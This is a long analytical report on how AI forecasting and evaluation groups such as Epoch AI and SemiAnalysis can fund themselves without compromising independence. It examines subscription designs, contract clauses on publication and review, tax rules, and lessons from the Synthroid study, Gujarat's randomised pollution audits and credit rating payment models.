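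Subscribers also expect something new at regular intervals. SemiAnalysis publishes newsletter articles about every two weeks and Core Research every week, while Artificial Analysis aims to test leading models within 24 hours of release. SemiAnalysis's monthly chart book includes a rotating selection from more than 250 datasets. If each dataset had a 5% chance of looking unusual in a given month by luck alone, about 12 would do so in a typical month, and an editor could fill the rotating section with noise. The chart book also repeats a core set of charts in every edition, which helps readers see when the previous month's jump has disappeared.

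Striking claims in research reports can move markets. In June 2026 SemiAnalysis published bearish reports on a type of memory used in AI chips and on co-packaged optics, which builds optical connections into chip packages. Micron's shares fell 13%, and shares in makers of optical parts also fell, according to 鉅亨網's *AI時代最強情報商 SemiAnalysis如何左右全球半導體市場？* (2026). 鉅亨網 adds that paying institutions receive the reports first, so ordinary investors often learned the reason only after prices had dropped.

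On 30 June, SemiAnalysis and the fund company Tema launched two exchange-traded funds, one for memory and one for optics. The optics fund held some of the shares that had just fallen. SemiAnalysis's defenders say the timing was a coincidence because such funds take months to prepare. If that is right, the funds were already in preparation when SemiAnalysis published its bearish reports, and readers needed to know about them then.

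Companies can also pressure analysts by controlling access. Patel says Nvidia briefly barred him from its events after he published some of what it planned to announce at a conference, according to The Information's *How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed Sway in Silicon Valley*. In March 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent about five minutes of a keynote on a SemiAnalysis benchmark that gave Nvidia top marks. Several days later Patel published a pessimistic note on Nvidia's upcoming Rubin chips.

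He offers the note as proof that flattery doesn't influence him, and it is some evidence of that. A less famous analyst might find such a note harder to publish, since Nvidia would lose little by excluding them. Epoch AI avoids part of this problem in its data on AI companies by relying on public statements and press reports. Its figures can still be wrong when a company exaggerates its revenue, but the company can't punish Epoch by withdrawing access.

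### Three designs for a nonprofit

A forecasting nonprofit that wants subscription income has to decide what to withhold. It could give the data away and charge for help using them, release everything free after a delay, or publish a free summary and charge for the details.

| Design | What customers pay for | What everyone else goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Free data, paid help | Calls, training, custom analysis | Advice on their own situation |
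| Delayed free release | Several months' head start | Current data |
| Free summary, paid detail | Full data, methods and reasoning | The means to check the summary |

Epoch AI gives its data away and charges for help. This model does the least harm to the public, but it loses most of the advantage of selling copies of the same product. An analyst who spends six hours with one client has to spend another six with the next, so income can grow only if staff work more hours.

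Delayed release suits data that stay useful for years. A historian or a student can wait six months for figures on AI chips, but journalists and regulators often can't. Anyone can still score the forecasts once they are released. The group would earn more from a longer delay, so its board should set the length in advance and make it hard to extend. Investors could find it worth paying to see the data even a week early, and a week's delay would do much less harm to everyone else.

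For the third quarter of 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) put an industry overview and a ranking of leading models in a free "Highlights" report and kept its analysis of new language models and their trends for subscribers. This works well as marketing. When the product is a forecast, outsiders can score it later if the group publishes the probability and sells the reasoning, but not if it publishes a vague summary and sells the probability.

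### Replacing a $2 million grant

Suppose a nonprofit runs a free database on a grant of $2 million a year, and the donor leaves. The group decides to charge $5,000 a year for access, about the price of a Pro subscription to Artificial Analysis. Serving each customer costs $1,000, mostly for support, billing and an occasional call with an analyst. Each subscription therefore leaves $4,000 towards the database:

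$2,000,000 ÷ ($5,000 − $1,000) = 500 subscriptions

The group probably needs more than 500 subscriptions, because it also has to pay salespeople. Two at $150,000 each would use up the surplus from another 75 subscriptions. If a fifth of the 575 customers then left each year, the group would have to find 115 new ones a year to replace them.

Raising the same $2 million would be harder if the group kept the data free and sold only help. If a $5,000 package of calls and custom analysis took $3,000 of staff time, each sale would leave $2,000, and the group would need 1,000 clients, not counting the cost of any salespeople.

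A group with 575 subscriptions may have fewer than 575 independent customers. One bank might buy 100 subscriptions for its staff, and losing that bank would cost the group $400,000 a year, a fifth of the old grant.

The public would lose more than the budget shows. If 20,000 people used the free database and 575 of them subscribed, more than 19,400 would lose access, although serving them had cost almost nothing. If the data was worth only $100 a year to each of them, the loss would be about $1.9 million a year, nearly as much as the grant.

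A press report quoted in Chip Briefing's *Visualising the AI buildout + Personal News* (2026) uses Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese companies had the equivalent of about 1.16 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, up from roughly 244,000 at the start of 2024. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese firms use abroad. If Epoch AI's data were available only to subscribers, a newspaper could subscribe and print the same number, but its readers could no longer look up how Epoch AI had reached it. Fewer people would also report mistakes to Epoch AI.

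The group would probably lose few sales by giving free accounts to journalists, academics and small charities. It would have to decide who qualifies, and it might be slow to approve someone who had criticised its forecasts. But if no other donor will pay, restricting the data to subscribers may be the only way to keep collecting them. The group could still release each year's data once the next year's were ready, and most subscribers would probably stay because they are paying for the current figures.

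## Contract clauses on publication, review and ownership

A group that sells the same forecast to hundreds of subscribers can't easily change it for one of them. A commissioned report, however, may have only one reader outside the group, and the terms of the contract determine whether anyone else can read it.

Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024), the AI company's standard contract for suppliers of all kinds, favors the client on nearly every point. There is no public evidence that a forecasting group has signed it, but a small group that accepts a large company's usual terms could easily end up with a similar contract.

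The UK government publishes model agreements, known as the Lambert toolkit, for universities that do research with companies. Its guidance, *University and business collaboration agreements* (2018), describes seven two-party agreements, six of which let academics publish. The exception is Agreement 5, which it recommends for contract research. Under that agreement, the client pays the full market rate and owns the results, and the researchers can't publish them. A forecasting group that chose Agreement 5 because it is labelled for contract research would start negotiations with a draft that bars publication.

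A better starting point is *Collaboration Agreement 1* (2018), under which the researchers own the results and the client normally pays at least the full cost of the work. The table compares it with Anthropic's form, the 1988 contract for Betty Dong's thyroid drug study (the case Metcalf described), and a research contract quoted in *Common use of Publications Clause in Contracts*, a page in Law Insider's database of contract wording.

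| Clause | Weak wording for the group | Strong wording for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The group needs the client's written consent (Dong's contract) | The group may publish unless the client objects in time, on listed grounds (Agreement 1) |
| Client review | The client inspects the work and pays only for what it accepts (Anthropic) | The group must consider comments but need not follow them (Law Insider) |
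| Ownership | The client owns everything made under the contract (Anthropic) | The group owns the results and the client may use them (Agreement 1) |
| Confidentiality | The finished work is the client's secret, with no end date (Anthropic) | Secrecy gives way to the right to publish and can end after a set number of years (Agreement 1) |
| Naming the client | The group can't identify the client in its marketing (Anthropic) | The group may list the client's payments in its annual report (Agreement 1) |
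| Cancellation | The client can stop the work at once (Anthropic) | The client gives three months' notice, and the right to publish survives (Agreement 1) |

### Publication and client review

A right to publish lets researchers release results whatever the client thinks of them. Under Agreement 1, they send the client the material 30, 60 or 90 days before submitting it for publication, as the parties chose. The client then has 15 or 30 days to object. It can ask for a delay, up to a maximum written into the contract, if it reasonably believes it needs the time to seek a patent or other legal protection. It can also block publication of confidential information that it supplied. If it doesn't object in time, the researchers can publish.

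Disliking the conclusion isn't a ground for objecting to publication. Companies don't claim that right in their own published arguments for control either. A guide from UIDP, an organisation that works on research contracts between universities and companies, summarises the industry view that companies want to remove their confidential information and generally find a delay for patent filings sufficient.

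Few forecasts contain anything a company could patent, so a forecasting group could refuse to let clients delay publication. If it does allow a delay, it should at least delete "or other protection" from the clause, because a client might argue that keeping a forecast secret is a way of protecting it.

Even a review limited to factual errors can change a conclusion. Suppose a group estimates that its client, a cloud company, owns 400,000 AI chips, and the client replies that the true number is 520,000 but confidential. The group can't cite the new figure, and readers can't check it. If the group uses it anyway, the client has raised the estimate by 30% without public evidence. The group could instead keep its own estimate and add that the client disputes it, or publish a wider range and explain why. It could also publish all the client's requested corrections with its replies, which would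 discourage the client from presenting objections to tone as factual corrections.

Clauses that let sponsors alter or delay research used to be common even at universities. In 1994, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University reported on a sample of university-industry research centres. The sponsor could delete information from a publication in 35% of the signed agreements and delay publication in 53%. Overall, 58% gave the sponsor at least one of these powers, and 30% gave it both. Contracts may have improved since then.

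### Ownership, secrecy and the client's name

Ownership of results can determine who may discuss them. *Model Collaboration Agreement 4A* (2018), another Lambert model, treats results that a party owns as its confidential information, but separately protects academic publication. In a contract without such protection, a group that gives up ownership of a dataset may also lose the right to discuss it, even if no clause mentions publication.

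A client can own the results without controlling publication, as under Agreement 4 in the same toolkit. OpenAI owns most FrontierMath problems, for example, but Epoch AI has still published scores. A group could therefore offer a client ownership of a test or dataset while keeping the right to publish its findings.

Anthropic's form combines ownership and confidentiality terms. It normally caps each side's liability at the amount of the contract, but the cap doesn't apply to breaches of confidentiality. A group that published a $50,000 report against the company's wishes could face a claim for far more than that.

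The form also bars suppliers from naming Anthropic as a customer in their marketing, and from making any public statement about the contract without written approval. Epoch AI's public client list includes Anthropic, for a small benchmark pilot in 2024, so Anthropic presumably approved the listing or signed different terms. Agreement 1 likewise stops either side from using the other's name in promotion without consent, but an optional clause allows the researchers to report the sums they received, which is the information readers most need. A forecasting group should make that clause compulsory and extend it to cover disclosure in the report itself, since few readers of a forecast will look up its author's annual accounts.

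### Cancellation and final payment

A client that can't block a report may still be able to stop the group from finishing it. Suppose a report is due in June, and in April the client sees a draft it doesn't like. Under Anthropic's form, the client could cancel that day. The group would have to stop work, hand over the unfinished draft and destroy its own copies. The client would pay for the share of the work already completed, so it would lose little by cancelling.

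Under Agreement 1, the same client could cancel only if the parties had included that right, and it would have to give at least three months' notice. It would pay for all the work done and any costs the researchers could no longer avoid, and would keep covering the employment costs of staff hired for the project until their contracts ended or the project was due to finish, whichever came first. Cancelling would cost the client almost as much as letting the report appear, and the researchers could still publish what they had.

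The final payment can give the client similar power. If the last 40% of the fee depends on the client accepting the report, a group that needs the money for salaries has a reason to soften a paragraph the client dislikes. The group can avoid this by making the last payment due when it delivers the draft and defining in advance what a complete draft contains.

### Epoch AI's consulting terms

Epoch AI's standard terms for paid consultations protect the group much better than a typical supplier contract would. Epoch AI owns everything it provides, including data, analysis and recommendations. The client may use the material only inside its own business, and Epoch AI can withdraw that permission. The client needs written consent each time it wants to quote the work or refer to Epoch AI in public. A chip maker, for example, can't cite a flattering number from a private call in a press release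 without that consent.

This rule also applies to advice that turned out to be wrong. A regulator that wanted to publish advice it had bought on these terms, perhaps to justify a decision, would have to ask Epoch AI first. Epoch AI might well agree, but outsiders would depend on its goodwill to see evidence of its mistakes.

Clients must also agree not to rely on the advice. Under the terms, no consultation is intended as the basis for any strategic, financial or other decision, and clients may not sue over it. Epoch AI's total liability is limited to what the client paid for the consultation in the previous six months. The rule against relying on the advice is odd, since Epoch AI prefers clients who make important decisions about AI. Epoch AI's shorter *General Disclaimer of Consulting Services* has more plausible wording, under which the work is not meant to be the "sole basis" for a decision.

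The disclaimer is reasonable because a fund that lost $10 million after a one-hour call might otherwise try to recover the money from a nonprofit. But the disclaimer also leaves the client with little remedy for careless work except to stop buying it.

Under one clause, staff may reuse general lessons from a consultation if they remember them without having tried to memorise them and don't reveal that the client was the source. After calls with five companies, for example, an analyst might realise that buyers are more worried about electricity than chips, and start a public study of power supply. Without this clause, each private conversation could make it riskier for the analyst to publish on that subject. But clients have to trust the analyst to tell a general lesson from a company secret, because nobody else can check what the analyst remembers.

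These terms don't oblige Epoch AI to publish anything. Epoch AI owns its analysis and can release it once it has removed the client's confidential information, and the client has no right to review the text first. But it could also keep an awkward finding private as a favour to the client without breaching the terms. The terms don't mention editorial independence or settle whether Epoch AI can name the client. Its commitments on these subjects are on its funding page, where it promises to disclose research sponsorship and data-access agreements "with industry", a phrase that doesn't cover governments.

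A large client may not accept Epoch AI's terms. Anthropic's form, for instance, cancels any terms that a supplier has posted online. But it allows the document describing a particular project to override the form if that document expressly names the terms it replaces. A group with little bargaining power could therefore ask for one sentence in that document restoring its right to publish, which a company's lawyers may find easier to approve than a new contract.

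### The thyroid drug study

Dong's study shows how much damage one consent clause can do. Rennie (1997) told the story in *Thyroid Storm*, an editorial in JAMA, the medical journal that published the study. He wasn't a neutral observer, since he was an editor at JAMA and worked at Dong's university, the University of California, San Francisco. But the company apologised in the same issue for blocking the paper, though it still disputed the conclusions.

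Flint Laboratories, which made the thyroid drug Synthroid, approached Dong about a study in 1987, a year after she published a letter favouring brand-name products including Synthroid. Both sides expected the study to show that Synthroid was better than its rivals. The contract made the data confidential and "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from Flint. Boots, another drug company, later took over Flint and acquired the right to withhold that consent.

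The university's rules prohibited such a clause. They allowed a sponsor 30 days to comment and another 60 if it needed to file a patent. Dong assumed the clause was routine, and until 1993 the university did not generally require a central office to review these contracts.

By the end of 1990, Dong's team had sent Boots the results, which showed no advantage for Synthroid. Boots spent the next four years attacking the study. It listed scores of supposed faults, including failures to do things the agreed plan had never required. Two university investigations found only minor problems. A university lawyer reassured Dong that such contracts had never prevented publication, and JAMA accepted the paper in November 1994.

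A new university lawyer then took the clause more seriously. A takeover of Boots was approaching, which raised the damages the company might claim, and the university told the researchers it wouldn't defend them if Boots sued. They withdrew the paper in January 1995. Two months later the German chemical company BASF bought Boots's drug business for $1.4 billion.

The company also had the data, and later that year its employees published their own analysis of it in another journal. They didn't credit Dong's team, reached the opposite conclusion and listed 18 "major study limitations". One of the employees was an associate editor of that journal. Dong's team couldn't publish the original analysis for comparison.

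The result came out because of pressure from outside the contract. The Wall Street Journal reported the dispute in April 1996. In November the US Food and Drug Administration told the company that its promotion of Synthroid had broken the law, and noted that the company had not disclosed Dong's results. That month the company agreed not to block the paper, and JAMA published it in April 1997 with its content unchanged.

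The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that Dong's team estimated patients would save $356 million a year if half of all prescriptions went to the generic form. Patients later sued, and The Nation reported that the company offered to settle for nearly $100 million. That is less than a third of one year's estimated savings, so the delay may still have been profitable.

A time limit on secrecy would have helped Dong, but such a limit can protect researchers less than it appears to. The Canadian university teachers' association (CAUT) published an inquiry into the case of Nancy Olivieri, a Toronto blood specialist who ran two trials of a drug for the company Apotex. The 1993 contract for the first trial let Apotex control the release of data for one year after the trial ended, and Apotex could end the trial whenever it liked. The 1995 contract for the second trial had no confidentiality clause.

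In 1996 Olivieri concluded that the drug was losing its effect and harming patients, and planned to tell them. Apotex disagreed, ended the trials and threatened legal action if she made her findings public, according to Martyn's *The Drug Trial*. She presented them at a scientific meeting anyway. If a one-year limit starts when a project ends, a client that can cancel at any time can choose when the year begins. A group should therefore count the year from a fixed date, such as the day it delivers its first draft.

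### A request for six more months

Suppose a cloud company commissions a forecast of demand for AI computing power at the end of 2027. The group sends a draft on 1 March, and the company has 30 days to point out factual errors. On 31 March the company sends two valid corrections and asks the group to wait until 30 September to publish, because the company will be raising money over the summer. The table shows how long the company could delay publication against the group's wishes.

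| Wording | Longest delay the client can impose |
|---|---|
| Consent clause in Dong's contract | No limit |
| Anthropic's form | No limit, and the client owns the report |
| Clause quoted by Law Insider | None for fundraising; up to 120 days, to 29 July, to protect intellectual property |
| University of California rule | None for fundraising; up to 60 days, to 30 May, for a patent |
| Agreement 1 | None for fundraising; up to the agreed maximum to seek legal protection |
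| Epoch AI's terms | None, and no 30-day review unless the parties add one |

Under the first two wordings, the client would not be bound by its offer to release the report in September and could change its mind in August. By 30 September, only three of the forecast's nine months would remain. The group would probably want to update the forecast, and the client could ask for another 30 days to review the new version. A contract should therefore allow only one review, followed by short checks of any changed figures.

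Even the stronger wordings allow the group to agree to wait. If the client hints at a $200,000 project in the autumn, the group may decide that delaying release until September is reasonable, and readers will never know that the client wanted a delay. Because a right to publish only helps if the group wants to use it, protecting readers requires a contractual duty to publish by a fixed date, with a short list of exceptions.

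The group could also announce the report's title, question, client and due date when it signs the contract. If nothing appeared by the due date, a journalist could ask why. Some clients would refuse this because the question is sensitive, and the group could then announce only that it had a confidential project and when the secrecy would end.

### What a contract can't fix

Readers can't enforce a contract's duty to publish. Agreement 1 lets the two parties change any term by signing an amendment, and outsiders have no right to stop them. Epoch AI's terms likewise give rights only to Epoch AI and its client. A group can make quiet changes harder by publishing its standard terms and listing every project in which it accepted weaker ones.

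A group also needs money to enforce its rights. Rennie thought that Dong's university could have asked a judge to rule on the consent clause, but the researchers feared a long court battle and didn't trust the university to defend them afterwards. A nonprofit with 15 staff is in a worse position than a large university, because the client will know it is unlikely to spend $150,000 on lawyers to publish a report that earned it $50,000.

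Clauses about drafts and data don't cover questions the client never asked. A group can reserve the right to publish its original proposal, which would show readers which questions the client removed. The proposal would not show questions the group left out because it expected the client to dislike them.

A contract also cannot oblige a client to hire the group again, so a client can influence a group without any clause. The American Thyroid Association, which received more than 60% of its commercial sponsorship from Synthroid's maker, debated sending the company a letter asking it to let Dong's paper appear. The paper's senior author stayed away, partly because the contract forbade him from discussing the study, and the members narrowly voted against sending the letter.

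Rennie suggested that academic societies cap each sponsor's contribution at, for example, 5% of the society's income. A society with thousands of members can make up the rest from membership fees. A forecasting group would need at least 20 clients to meet the same limit, and a group with ten staff would struggle to serve that many.

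## Separating paid work from public research

A group with ten staff may be unable to limit each client to 5% of its income, but it can set rules on who talks to clients, which ones to turn away and what to tell the public about its clients. These rules cover every project, so staff don't have to negotiate the same protections in each contract.

### Staff, limits and lists

In the strictest arrangement, the people who serve clients have no say over public research. Epoch AI does almost the opposite by offering clients a one-hour call with a senior analyst "matched to your question". A fund that asks about chip supply will probably speak to somebody who publishes on chip supply, because it is paying for knowledge that a separate sales team wouldn't have.

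Some evidence that separation makes judgements more accurate comes from credit rating agencies, which grade bonds and other debts by how likely the borrower is to repay. Griffin and Tang, cited in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), found that one agency's surveillance team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team. The difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

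A small group can let its analysts talk to clients and keep only a few decisions separate. The person who negotiates the fee shouldn't edit the report, and no analyst's pay should depend on whether a client renews. A 10% commission on a $200,000 contract would give an analyst a $20,000 incentive to soften the report.

Staff investments need a rule too. Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI, sets one in its *Editorial standards and ethics*. Its staff can't own shares in individual companies they cover, or funds that specialise in AI, though they may own broad index funds. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company can't cover that company directly. Epoch AI holds semiconductor and AI stocks itself, so it could hardly ask its staff to follow a similar investment rule without changing its own portfolio.

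The effect of a limit on any one client's share of income depends on what the group counts as income. Suppose a group receives $4 million in grants and $1 million in fees, and one client pays $600,000 of the fees. That client provides 12% of the group's total income but 60% of its fees. If the fees pay for a separate team of four, that team depends mostly on one client, which the 12% figure does not reflect. The group could instead estimate how many jobs it would lose if the client left, and keep enough in reserve to pay those people for a year.

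Readers can check a published rule about refusing clients more easily than they can check private refusals. If a group announces that it takes no money from companies whose products it ranks, one such company on its client list would show that it had broken the rule. Client lists would also be more useful if they gave fees in bands, such as $30,000 to $100,000, because readers could see which clients pay the most without competitors learning the exact price of a job.

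Epoch AI's promise to reinvest its profits from paid work is a limited safeguard, because a charity has no owners to pay a profit to and has to spend the money on its purposes anyway. Reinvestment can even spread clients' influence through a group. If fees from AI companies pay for half of a public database, the people who run it have a reason to keep those companies happy, even if they never meet the clients.

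### Epoch AI's six questions

Epoch AI asks itself six questions when it chooses whom to work with. Outsiders can check some of the answers.

| Question | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| Does the partner make important decisions about AI? | The partner's name, if the job is large enough to list |
| Will the project deepen Epoch AI's understanding of AI? | The subject, if Epoch AI gives one |
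| Will the work be public? | Whether a report or dataset appeared |
| Will Epoch AI have full editorial independence over publishable outputs? | Only indirect signs, such as bad news about a client |
| Will Epoch AI learn from the partner? | Very little |
| Is it a good deal? | Very little, because Epoch AI doesn't publish its fees |

The version that Epoch AI published in June 2025 had only five questions and lacked the one about editorial independence, although Epoch AI did promise in the essay to share what the data shows without tailoring it to a narrative. By adding the question later, Epoch AI gave its critics something more specific to hold it to.

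Epoch AI doesn't say when its criteria for paid work would lead it to refuse a job. It prefers public work but makes exceptions, and three of the 17 entries on its client list are consultations with no stated subject. A private question from an investor could fall short on public release but still do well on what Epoch AI would learn and earn.

None of the six questions covers whether the client would profit from a particular answer, how much of Epoch AI's income the client already provides, or whether Epoch AI also measures the client's products. The questions help Epoch AI find useful work but do less to prevent conflicts of interest.

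The rule of charging at least as much as industry consultants do sets a minimum price but no maximum. A company that pays $300,000 for work that a consultant would do for $100,000 has in effect made a gift of $200,000, and it may expect goodwill in return. Epoch AI's consultation terms partly address this by describing every payment as fair market value. If either side thinks a payment could endanger the group's tax exemption, the two must try to adjust or refund it. If they can't fix the problem within 60 days, Epoch AI may return the money and end the agreement.

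Outsiders can't verify the rule from Epoch AI's own pages. Government purchasing notices sometimes give a job's price, but comparing it with a consultant's rates also requires knowing how many days the job took.

### Taxes on research income

American charities generally pay no income tax on work that serves their purpose, but they do pay it on profits from unrelated business. In *Midwest Research Institute v. United States* (1983), a case about a nonprofit research institute, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri said the tax applies to a business that the charity carries on regularly and that isn't substantially related to its purpose. Congress taxed this income because it thought it unfair for charities to compete untaxed against ordinary companies.

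Section 512(b) of the tax code excludes some research income even if the work is unrelated. Baylor University's *400.8 Research* (2022) lists exclusions for research for the US government, research by a college, university or hospital for anyone, and research by an organisation that operates primarily to do fundamental research and makes the results freely available to the public. An earlier version of the law, quoted in a 1954 ruling by the IRS, the federal tax agency, also excluded research for American states and local governments.

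The government exclusion is valuable to RAND, which gets most of its revenue from federal agencies. It does not apply to work for the three public bodies on Epoch AI's client list, because they are all British or European.

The exclusion for fundamental research also covers only basic research, not applied research, according to the National Academies' *Technology Commercialization* (1998). A study of how AI models improve as developers use more computing power might count as basic. A forecast of how many chips one cloud company will need probably wouldn't, even if the group published it. Running a client's model through standard tests might not count as research, since the regulations leave out activities that ordinarily go along with commercial operations.

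A group might not need either exclusion if the paid work serves its charitable purpose. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 76-296* (1976) considered an exempt scientific organisation that did research for private companies. Tax Notes reports that the sponsor paid for the work and received the results and any patents. The IRS decided that such research was in the public interest if the organisation published the results promptly. If it withheld them, or delayed publication for much longer than it reasonably needed to establish ownership rights, the research became an unrelated business.

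A forecasting group can use this ruling when it negotiates with a client. For example, if the cloud company wants to hold back a forecast while it raises money, the group could explain that a delay for a patent is compatible with charitable research, but a delay for fundraising might make the fee taxable. Under the ruling, a sponsor can also own the results without making the work private business, provided that the public can read them.

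Private advice is harder to defend on these grounds. In its terms, Epoch AI includes support for informed decisions "by private and public institutions" in its mission. That wording helps it argue that a call with a hedge fund serves its charitable purpose, but the IRS may disagree.

The tax on unrelated business income would usually be small, because it falls on profit. If private advice brought in $500,000 and cost $400,000 to provide, the federal tax at the corporate rate of 21% would be about $21,000. A bigger danger is that unrelated work grows until the IRS questions whether the organisation is still a charity. American charities must make public their returns for this tax, so a reader can see whether a group treats any of its client income as unrelated.

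### A separate company

A charity with a large unrelated business can move it into a taxable subsidiary, an ordinary company that the charity owns. The company sells the advice, pays corporate tax on its profit and can send the rest to the charity as dividends, usually without further tax. This protects the charity's tax exemption and makes it harder for a client who sues to reach the charity's funds.

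A subsidiary can also separate staff by having its own analysts, managers and board, and the charity can withhold unpublished research from it. But the charity still benefits from the subsidiary's profits. If dividends paid for a third of the charity's budget, its director would notice when the subsidiary lost an AI company as a client.

Moving paid work into a subsidiary might also mean that outsiders learn less about the clients. A charity's annual return is public, unlike an ordinary company's, although the charity has to name its subsidiaries and report some figures about them. A group should therefore publish the subsidiary's client list and revenue as if the charity had earned the money itself.

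Epoch AI sells consultations directly through its nonprofit corporation. Client income was probably a small part of its budget in 2025, so a subsidiary with its own board and accounts would have cost a lot for little benefit. The case for one would be stronger if the group earned several million dollars a year from investors who wanted private answers.

### Auditors who couldn't choose their clients

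If a group moves its paid work into a subsidiary, each client still chooses the researcher and pays for the work. An experiment in Gujarat, a state in western India, stopped clients from doing either.

Gujarat requires plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Before the experiment, the plants hired and paid the auditors themselves. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, when a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements, even though the regulator could strike off those who filed false reports and an audit firm could work for one plant for at most three years in a row.

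Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator and randomly put 233 of 473 eligible plants into a new system for 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

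Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements found that 59% of the plants exceeded it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

The new system cut false reports of this kind by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly for plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from better firms joining. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 28%, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reduction. Auditors in the new system still cheated sometimes, reporting 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

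The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing. They thought the parts depended on each other. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with repeat measurements.

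A blogger at gulzar05 (2015) objected that the old system was so bad that almost any independent audit would have been better. He noted that some Indian states already assigned independent auditors at random for small engineering works, such as school buildings, but he credited the study with creating the momentum to overcome resistance inside the pollution board. Gujarat adopted random assignment in 2015, and software now makes the assignments so that neither auditors nor officials can choose. Plants still pay for the audits, at a fixed cost, but no longer choose their auditor (J-PAL).

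### Who pays for bond ratings

Standard & Poor's, a credit rating agency, charged investors for its bond ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same change four years earlier. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

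Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P until S&P switched to charging issuers. S&P's ratings then rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category, which closed the gap. The increase lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a higher rating.

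*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) interprets the same increase differently. It found that after agencies began charging issuers, they predicted defaults more accurately and in a more timely way, relative to agencies that investors paid. Companies may have shared more private information with an agency they had hired, so the higher ratings could have been more accurate. Similarly, a forecasting group might raise its estimate of an AI company's progress because the company has shown it new information.

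Two other findings are harder to explain by better information. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with an agency had higher ratings than similar companies but didn't default less often. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, a study of Indian agencies, found that an agency which also sold an issuer other services rated it 0.3 notches (steps on the rating scale) higher than other agencies did. Companies that bought those services also defaulted more often than others with the same rating. Forecasting groups that sell strategy advice to an AI company and also publish scores for its models have a similar mix of income.

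Charging investors brings a different bias. Egan-Jones, a rating agency funded by subscriptions, gave more optimistic and less accurate ratings to companies whose bonds or shares more of its clients held, according to *Conflicts of interest in subscriber-paid credit ratings* (2024). In 2013 the SEC sanctioned the agency for misstatements in its application for official registration. *Investor-Paid Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2020) says Egan-Jones had falsely claimed not to know its clients' investments. In that paper's experiment, raters paid by investors leaned towards their clients' positions, but less when sophisticated investors were likely to scrutinise the rating.

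A forecasting group could have its negotiator ask what a fund owns, use the answer to decide whether to accept the job, and not share it with the analyst. The analyst may guess the holdings from the questions, but a guess is probably less tempting than a list.

American lawmakers considered something close to the Gujarat system. A provision in the US Code (2020) told the SEC to consider assigning credit rating agencies to certain complex securities so that issuers couldn't choose their own. SEC staff studied the idea in the *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012) and, according to the law firm Orrick, recommended a roundtable. The SEC held one in May 2013. Two of its advisory committees were still examining how agencies are paid shortly before the pandemic, according to the Progressive Policy Institute. Gujarat's regulator had asked for help fixing its audits, which may be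 why a trial there led to a reform within a few years.

### A wall between analysts and bankers

In 2003 ten large Wall Street firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle allegations that their investment bankers had influenced stock research. The firms kept both businesses but had to separate them. Bankers could no longer help set analysts' pay or decide which companies the analysts covered, and analysts could no longer help win banking business. The firms also had to give customers research from independent providers for five years.

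Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that after the settlement, analysts whose firms had banking ties to a company were no more likely than others to recommend its shares, but were still more reluctant to recommend selling them. Regulators had introduced other rules at about the same time, so the change can't all be credited to the settlement.

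The settlement may have done less to improve long-term forecasts. Agrawal and Chen had linked over-optimism about long-term growth to brokerage commissions, not investment banking, and separating analysts from bankers does not remove the pressure to earn commissions. A forecasting group could make the same mistake by guarding against influence from AI companies when most of its optimism came from wanting to keep investors subscribed.

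### What forecasting groups could copy

Forecasting groups could copy the central fund without waiting for a law. Suppose five AI companies and three investors each paid $150,000 a year to a university, which used the $1.2 million to commission public forecasts at fixed fees. A company that disliked one report could leave the fund, but it couldn't use the same money to hire a more agreeable group. The fund would still face pressure if all eight payers wanted the same result, such as a forecast that AI would keep improving quickly.

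The fee should cover the full cost of the work, since low audit prices in Gujarat were a sign that auditors had skipped work. Epoch AI's rule of charging at least as much as consultants helps with this, though outsiders can't verify everything about the rule.

Random assignment is harder with so few suppliers. More than 30 audit firms, all doing much the same job, took part in each year of the Gujarat experiment, whereas only two or three groups may be able to estimate the world's stock of AI chips. The university could still choose between them at random. Clients would also need a reason to join, because nobody has to buy a forecast, whereas Gujarat's plants had to have an audit. Laws that require audits of AI developers would give clients a reason to join for audit work.

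A second group could easily check model evaluations by rerunning a random fifth of them. It could also recount the chips in a data centre from the same satellite images. For a forecast about 2032, there is nothing to measure yet, so the second group would have to make its own forecast from the same evidence without seeing the first. If that cost $30,000 for a $60,000 report, checking one report in five would add an average of $6,000 to the cost of each report.

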